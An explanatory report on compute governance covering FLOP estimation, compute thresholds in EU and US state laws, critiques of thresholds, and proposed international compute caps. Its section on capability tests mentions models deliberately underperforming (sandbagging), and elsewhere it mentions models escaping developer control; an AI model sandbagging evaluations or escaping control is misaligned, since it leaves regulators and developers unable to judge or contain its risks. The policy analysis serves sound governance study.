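# The purposes of compute governance: safety, accountability and national AI autonomy

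## What is compute governance, and which purposes can it serve?

Compute governance is the use of rules about access to advanced computing to shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI systems, as well as the chips and data centres that supply it. Governments already practise compute governance by restricting exports of advanced chips, paying for public supercomputers and making developers report very large training runs. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) calls compute a lever for AI policy. The aims it lists differ widely and include limiting misuse, supporting domestic industry and competing with other states.

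Much of the debate concerns safety, accountability, and a state's freedom to run AI on its own terms. A rule that serves one of these purposes may do little for the others or even work against them.

### Chips, data centres and cloud rental

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. For a language model, developers run text through the network in tokens (words or pieces of words), compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. They then tune the model to follow instructions and to get better at particular skills such as coding. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or actions.

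Producing a single answer, known as inference, takes a tiny fraction of the computing that a training run takes, but a popular service produces billions of answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload. The share is lower at a company that builds new models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and research and training combined. A rule that counts only training therefore leaves out a great deal of computing.

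Both kinds of work run on AI chips, processors that specialise in doing enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". Developers need thousands of these chips working together, so they house them in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy power supply, cooling and fast networks. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. OpenAI's whole fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier.

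The company that uses the chips often does not own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent access over a network from compute providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. With this arrangement, called cloud rental, a government can place a duty on the developer, the provider or both.

### Counting the operations in a training run

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers). For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

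training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding four more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses this reasoning but leaves out the attention operation, by which the network relates tokens to one another, because it typically took less than 10% of the total compute.

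Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient test, because Meta published all the numbers. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That agrees with the figure Meta reported.

One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would need about 89 days to do the work of the Llama run. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, provided the developer believes the estimate is accurate within 30%.

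The arithmetic is easy, but deciding what to count is harder. Some models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only part of their parameters for each token, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the practice of counting only the active ones. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates 100 private training samples and keeps 10 must count the compute for all 100, but may leave out failed experiments. If the new model learned from the outputs of a larger one (distillation), the compute used to train the larger model is also left out, so a small model can gain considerable ability this way and still have a low official total.

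### Why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent

Compute interests regulators because it has greatly affected what AI can do. Heim and colleagues report that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, and researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which a model's performance on its training task improves as its compute grows. Some systems perform well with much less compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took, yet outperformed humans at its task. Rules on compute therefore suit risks that come from a small number of very large models but are a poor fit for small specialised ones.

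Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute governable. The first is that it is detectable, because a large cluster needs a large building and a lot of electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. However, finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it, and a determined owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site.

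Compute is also excludable. A chip doing one customer's work cannot do another's at the same time, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect a user. No one can control a published algorithm this way, since anyone can copy it almost for free. Sastry and colleagues cite the United States government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

The claim that compute is quantifiable needs more qualification than it usually gets. Chips have published specifications and can be counted, but outsiders have to estimate how many exist. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on company accounts, analysts and press reports, yet most of its ranges span a factor of about two because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. Makers, sellers and owners have the exact numbers in their records, but a government would need a legal power to obtain them.

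The last property is a concentrated supply chain, in which a few companies control essential steps in making and supplying AI chips. Sastry and colleagues scored compute, the other inputs to AI, and the finished model on all four properties.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
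| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These scores are plausible, but they are judgements rather than measurements. A scientist's citation count is a poor guide to their ability, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track or direct people. Once a model has been trained, a thief or a legitimate user can copy it and run the copy on relatively few chips, so compute gives a government more control over how a model is built than over how it is later used. Sastry and colleagues take this as a reason to regulate development as well as deployment.

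Their supply-chain facts date from 2020 to 2024. At that time the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines TSMC depends on. TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020. International Business Times' *10 Best AI Chip Makers 2026*, a popular ranking and only a rough guide, still puts TSMC's share at the leading edge at nearly 90%.

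Chip design looks less concentrated than it did, partly because the available figures measure different things. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, puts Nvidia's share of the computing power of all AI chips, including those Google and Amazon design for themselves, at over 60%. We can't tell from these two figures how far Nvidia's market share has fallen, if at all. But a rule that covered only Nvidia's products would miss a large minority of the world's AI compute.

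Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Nvidia's sales are also concentrated, with four or five customers providing about half of its data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures that Epoch AI collected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share of the world total at about a quarter and the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei has also overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed, so Western governments can now influence only one of the supply chains that matter.

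The owners of AI chips and the leading AI developers are different groups, and most chips are outside the organisations that build the most advanced models. Epoch AI's central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents used by the five largest developers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the number sold by then at roughly 20 million, though not all of these had been installed.

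This concentration makes a regulator's work easier if the regulator has authority over the companies. The United States has that authority over the five largest owners. Most other states depend on chips and providers that are under another government's authority, so the concentration is a weakness for them.

### Three capacities, and the question they leave open

Sastry and colleagues describe three things a government can do better if it controls compute. Visibility is the ability to know who is building and using advanced AI, for example through reports from cloud providers. Allocation is the ability to influence which AI systems exist, when they exist, and who has them, by giving some users more compute and others less. Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule. Proposals for enforcement range from limits on how many chips can work together to a digital lock that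 allows a training run only if several parties agree.

The paper calls these "capacities". Heim and colleagues, who had helped write it, called them kinds of "goals" in a shorter article a month later. "Capacities" is the better word, because each can serve different ends. If a government keeps a register of every large cluster of AI chips on its territory, a safety regulator could use it to find out who is able to train a dangerous model. An investigator could use it to trace the operator of a system that had already done harm, and a ministry could use it to find out how much of the country's computing power foreign companies own. An authoritarian government could use the same register to find and shut down its critics' computers.

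Allocating computing power can also serve different purposes. The United States set up its National AI Research Resource to give researchers access to computing they could not otherwise afford. A government could instead build a large reserve of chips and release or withhold them to change the pace of AI development. Whether either policy is a good idea depends on what the government wants and who can stop it.

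### Safety, accountability and national AI autonomy

Safety here means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether from accidents, malicious users or a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Safety rules tend to apply before harm occurs. Heim and colleagues argue that penalties after the fact are enough for many problems with AI, but that some harms would be too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, and they would accept controls in advance for these.

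An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if a harmful output can be traced to a particular model, regulators could work with the compute provider to shut the system down and identify who deployed it. This information makes the deployer accountable only if a court, regulator or other body can then demand an explanation and act on it.

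National AI autonomy is a state's ability to obtain, run and regulate AI as it chooses, without another state or company being able to stop it. Laws and papers often call it AI sovereignty. According to Sastry and colleagues, a country that relies on foreign-owned data centres or data centres abroad risks espionage, sabotage, sudden price rises and political interference.

The three purposes of compute governance raise different questions about a training run on rented chips. The safety question is whether the run should go ahead and under what precautions. The accountability question is who ordered it and to whom they must answer. The autonomy question is whether a foreign provider or government could switch it off. A country could settle the autonomy question by building its own data centre, but this would leave the other two open.

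Compute governance also serves other purposes. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 largely to hold back a rival's technology, especially its military capabilities. The United States and the European Union have each committed about $50 billion in subsidies to build up their semiconductor industries. Reports on compute use can help governments weigh the environmental harm of AI against its benefits.

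### Four choices in every rule

Whoever writes a rule on compute has to settle four matters, and the answers usually reveal more about its purpose than the preamble does.

- **What is measured.** The rule may count operations in a training run, chips in a building, hours of cloud rental or electricity.
- **Who bears the duty.** It may fall on the developer, the compute provider, the data-centre owner or the chip maker. They know different things. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses, when, and with how much internet traffic, which may be enough to tell training from inference but says little about what the model can do.
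- **Who receives the information.** It may go to a regulator at home, a foreign government, an international body or the public.
- **What follows a breach.** The answer may be a fine, an order to withdraw a model, the loss of access to chips, or nothing.

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for the cumulative compute that went into a model, according to the European Commission's guidelines. The model's provider, usually its developer, must notify the Commission when a model passes this threshold. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model, require safety measures or a recall, and, from 2 August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

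An international chip registry, one of the proposals that Sastry and colleagues discuss, would count chips by having makers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a ledger. Auditors could then check the ledger and establish who was liable if chips went missing. Sastry and colleagues worry that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse such a record. How it is used depends largely on who keeps it. An international body could use it to verify an agreement between states. If the government of the chip-exporting country kept it alone, that government would know every other country's holdings and could also cut off their supply.

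## How do compute thresholds bring risky AI under safety oversight?

The most common safety rule on compute attaches duties to any model trained with more than a set number of operations, known as a compute threshold. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws of this kind. These laws allow training runs of any size, as long as the developer meets the duties that apply above the threshold.

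### From compute to danger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) bases the case for thresholds on three correlations: training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and under the scaling laws it falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises.

The link between loss and capabilities is looser. Models that predict text better are usually better at practical tasks too, but on some tasks larger models have done worse, and some skills seem to appear suddenly. Part of that suddenness comes from how people score the tests. If a maths test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, scores can stay flat and then jump, even though the model was improving all along.

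Greater capability makes a model more dangerous in two ways. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. People also give more capable models more important work, so their failures do more damage. The amount of harm also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well a society copes with an attack. Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is therefore "a very crude proxy for risk".

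Its great advantage is timing. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but a developer has to settle the model's size and the amount of data before training starts. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The formula from the previous section gives:

6 × (500 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The company therefore knows in advance that the run will pass every general threshold now in law, and it can tighten security before there is a model to steal. A compute provider can check the compute figure against its own records of chip use without seeing the model or the data.

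A compute threshold selects models for closer examination without implying that they are dangerous. Heim and Koessler compare it to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. A large number of users doesn't prove that a platform is harmful, but it is a reasonable way to decide which platforms to examine first.

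### What the laws require

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the federal government about planned and current training, describe how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order required developers only to report on red-teaming and security measures, not to carry them out, contrary to some accounts. Heim and Koessler point out, however, that a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold of 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

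The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

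California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, returned to the threshold of 10^26 operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold and has used, or intends to use, that much compute themselves. This seems to exclude a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's large model.

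The California law has two tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. These larger developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

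New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has much the same scope. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and says large developers must publish safety protocols. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

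Illinois went further than the other two states. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is the only one of the three state laws that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must be audited every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to public bodies, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

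| Law | Compute threshold | Who has the fullest duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biology) | Any developer above the line | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Any provider above the line | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
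| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which includes practically every major developer in the world.

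### Hooker's critique and the "first filter" reply

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known attack on thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), concluding that they are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her complaints is that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. The American biology threshold shows the danger of guessing. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, yet Hooker saw no sign that models of this kind were clearly riskier than earlier ones.

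Her main argument is that small models keep catching up with large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She also notes that Llama-3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. This example supports her argument, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. According to their developers, Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon used only about five times as much training compute.

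Hooker also objects that compute thresholds treat two models with the same FLOP total as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. Many products combine several models, each perhaps well below the threshold, and the laws she examined did not say whether to add up their compute. A developer could avoid the American biology threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training set.

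Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker is criticising thresholds for failing at a job they should not have. They agree that compute should not decide which safety measures a developer must take. They think it should be an "initial filter" that brings a model to the regulator's attention, with closer tests then determining what the developer must do. A crude measure is acceptable if the duties attached to it are cheap and easy to lift. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, another critical essay, partly agrees. It accepts that a threshold was good enough for getting the leading companies to talk to the federal government, but objects to using one for rules that impose real costs.

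Using a compute threshold as a first filter works well for harmless models above it, because their developers only do some extra paperwork and, in the EU, can ask for an exemption. It works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which don't get the closer tests. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate such models. California's law has no equivalent and only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models. Whether thresholds work therefore depends mainly on how often a dangerous model is likely to fall below them.

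### Reasoning models, distillation and GPT-5

Since that exchange, developers have found new ways to improve models that add little or nothing to the official total, such as spending more compute on inference. A "reasoning model" works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and users can have a model produce many answers and keep the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such techniques can greatly change a model's risks without extra training compute. A model could therefore pass a safety check on short answers but become more dangerous when a user pays for longer ones.

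Training has also changed. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which they call pre-training, and then tune it, which they call post-training. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because the later stages usually added about 1% more and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They also thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling.

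OpenAI's GPT-5 is a test case for both views. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI attributes this to methods for training reasoning models. These methods appeared around September 2024 and let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

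Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing the compute used for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months if pre-training compute stayed the same. This counts against the advice to measure only pre-training, and supports the decision by California and the EU to count post-training as well.

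The case also shows that the level of a threshold strongly affects which models it covers. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a common estimate, three times that is 6 × 10^25, which is well above the European threshold but below the American states' threshold. The states may therefore have set their threshold too high to cover some of the best models of 2025.

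GPT-5 is weaker evidence against compute as such. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, and expected GPT-6 to need more training compute again. Developers had gained a lot from post-training while it still took little compute, but they could not keep increasing post-training compute at that rate for much more than a year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* claims that frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. That claim is now too strong, although the best models still come from very large training runs.

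Distillation is a more lasting problem, since a developer can keep a capable model's official compute total low by training it on a larger model's answers. According to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, this may not exempt the developer from the EU AI Act's rules, because the Act also lets regulators classify a model by its performance on tests.

New York originally tried to close this gap with a separate trigger for smaller models. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the first version applied this trigger to models with capabilities similar to a frontier model's if their compute cost more than $5 million. The final version follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and has no such trigger.

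Small models also catch up with frontier models when no one is trying to avoid the law. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that open models that run on a personal computer follow so closely behind the frontier that new capabilities are likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. A threshold can therefore give a regulator early notice of a dangerous capability, and perhaps some months to prepare, but it can't keep the capability confined to the companies under supervision.

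### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then:

years for a tenfold fall = log 10 ÷ log g

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, it drops tenfold in about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold each year, the same drop takes about 1.3 years. If the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP exactly matched some worrying capability when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, then two years later a developer could reach that capability with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at the slower rate or 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP at the faster one, both far below the threshold.

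Nobody knows the rate very precisely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, estimated in 2020 that the compute needed to match an early image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, or fallen about 1.7-fold each year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later put the halving time for image recognition at nine months, with a 95% interval from four to 25 months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it was about eight months, with an interval from five to 14. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so the threefold case is close to their central estimate and the sixfold case is slightly above their range.

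Even these figures may not measure what a safety regulator cares about. Heim and Koessler note that there are only a few studies and that researchers disagree about which measure of performance to use. A model's loss is easy to track, but a fall in the compute needed to reach a given loss does not measure the fall in compute needed to build a model that can help someone make a weapon. Progress can also come in large steps, as it did with the reasoning methods.

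Meanwhile, more models are exceeding the threshold. Heim and Koessler priced a training run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental, and cited research in which the compute a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can thus come to miss some dangerous models while covering harmless ones.

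It is hard to say whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, for example if experience shows that models of a certain size are safe or if society gets better at dealing with them. Cheaper chips, by contrast, let more people afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP but do not make that model more dangerous.

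The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the state should update its definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it, and both considerations favour compute. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to change the law.

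Hooker would prefer a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10%. This would keep the number of models under review manageable as the technology changed. But developers could not be sure before training whether their models would be reviewed, and regulators would need information on many models to rank them. Regulators would also have to examine the top models even in a year when none of them was dangerous.

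### Tests of capability, spending and revenue

Testing what a model can do measures its risk much more directly than counting the operations used to train it. Regulators could give a model tasks in hacking or biology and impose stricter duties if it did well. But a poor result is only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, and testers may not find the prompt that brings out a skill. Developers can choose favourable tests, and a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Testing also can't begin until the model is at least partly trained.

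For these reasons, Heim and Koessler would use compute first and capability tests second. California's law does something similar. A large developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must define and assess its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law's weakness is that the developer writes the standard it must meet.

Some researchers have proposed "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in algorithms. If a new method gives the same performance with half the operations, each operation counts double. This would correct for the way a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve, but regulators would have to agree on a measure of performance and obtain enough information from companies to apply it. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now.

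Lawmakers have also tried triggers based on money. The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly used the same two figures but required a model to exceed only one of them. Spending is easy to estimate in advance, but a fixed sum buys more compute every year. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and on the trend they cite, it would buy twice as many 2.1 years later. A spending trigger would therefore let larger and larger training runs go unexamined, even as better algorithms made smaller ones more capable.

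The revenue test in the three state laws has a different aim, which is to limit the most expensive duties to companies that can afford them. Because California counts the revenue of affiliates, a large company cannot avoid these duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. But revenue does not measure how dangerous a model is. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and little revenue would have only the lighter duties in California, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

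## Could limits on compute slow AI development, and could they be checked?

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP brings a model under scrutiny, but the developer may still train and sell it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes using the same number as a compute cap, an upper limit on the computing that anyone may use or own. Any training run above it would be illegal. Several governments have adopted thresholds, but caps on AI training are still proposals, mostly from people who fear that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe.

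### Limits on training runs, chips and speed

Most designs cap the compute used in a single training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set numerical limits. These four, all from 2025, are the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues; a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit; *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

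| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Forbidden above | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

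The loosest cap is a thousand times higher than the strictest. At the price Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000 and one of 10^27 FLOP about $700 million. The MIRI draft would therefore stop many start-ups as well as the largest companies. It also sets a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Meta could not have trained Llama 3.1 405B under the first two proposals and would have needed a licence under the other two.

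A limit on processing speed effectively limits how many chips can work together. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second, so Miotti's ban would begin at roughly 10,000 H100s and Aguirre's at roughly 100,000. In Miotti's plan, the speed limit matters more than the cap on a training run's total operations, because a system at the speed limit, working at half its peak speed, would need more than six years to reach the cap of 10^27.

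A government could also cap the stock of chips that a state or company owns. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists no proposal with such a quota. The closest measures are caps on chip production, which the MIRI draft and Al Ramiah's proposal both include. These would limit the world's supply without setting each owner's share.

Governments could also prepare for a pause and decide later whether to impose one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development on demand. The team hopes governments would eventually use it for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium. The proposal is politically attractive because governments could build the switch without first agreeing that AI is too dangerous. However, much of the expense and intrusion would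 come early, because governments would have to find and monitor the chips well before any pause.

### The case for buying time

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they aim to build systems that outperform people at most mental work, and many experts think they will succeed within a few years. MIRI's team believes that nobody yet knows how to make such systems pursue goals compatible with human survival, and that a failure could be irreversible. It argues that competition makes this worse, because a company or state that fears losing a race has less time for safety research and may overlook signs of danger. If a limit bound all of them, each could slow down without falling behind. The Halt would last until researchers had good reason to think progress could resume safely, which might take decades.

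The value of a pause depends largely on whether safety researchers can make progress by studying today's models, which would give them a chance to catch up. If the important problems only show up in more capable models, researchers would learn less during the pause, and the world would still wait longer for AI's benefits. MIRI's team accepts that a Halt would be hard to implement, would delay benefits and is "not a complete strategy".

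The team also argues that people who doubt the extinction risk should still want an Off Switch, because it would help against terrorism and other security threats. This is the weaker part of the case. A government mainly worried about terrorists could check who rents large numbers of chips, which would cost far less than preparing to stop the whole industry.

### What a cap would leave untouched

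Developers improve AI by using more compute and by using it more efficiently, and a cap on compute stops only the first. A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let c be the yearly growth in the compute behind leading systems, and let g again stand for the yearly gain in efficiency. Then:

years under a cap to match one year without it = log(c × g) ÷ log g

Heim and colleagues reported that compute grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, or about 4.5 times a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, progress that would have taken one year would take about 2.4 years under a cap at the current frontier. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would take about 1.8 years. A cap below the frontier would add some delay at the start, while developers worked their way back to the current level.

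This calculation assumes that algorithms would improve as quickly under a cap as without one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) gives evidence on both sides. It cites Barnett's finding that developers had worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (a leading Chinese model) with less than the equivalent of eight H100s, half the number at which even the MIRI draft would begin monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A cap would make those ideas harder to test, so the delay could be longer than the formula suggests. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back AI research.

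Scher concludes that a lasting halt would also need restrictions on research. He guesses that criminalizing frontier AI research would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Such a law would intrude much more on people's lives than a cap on compute, since the state would police what scientists study as well as what companies build.

A halt in chip production would still leave about 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, and a cap on training would not stop their owners from using them for inference. Scher notes that under the MIRI draft, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could go on serving their existing models. Some users could get more capable AI by using more compute for each answer, even if nobody trained a larger model.

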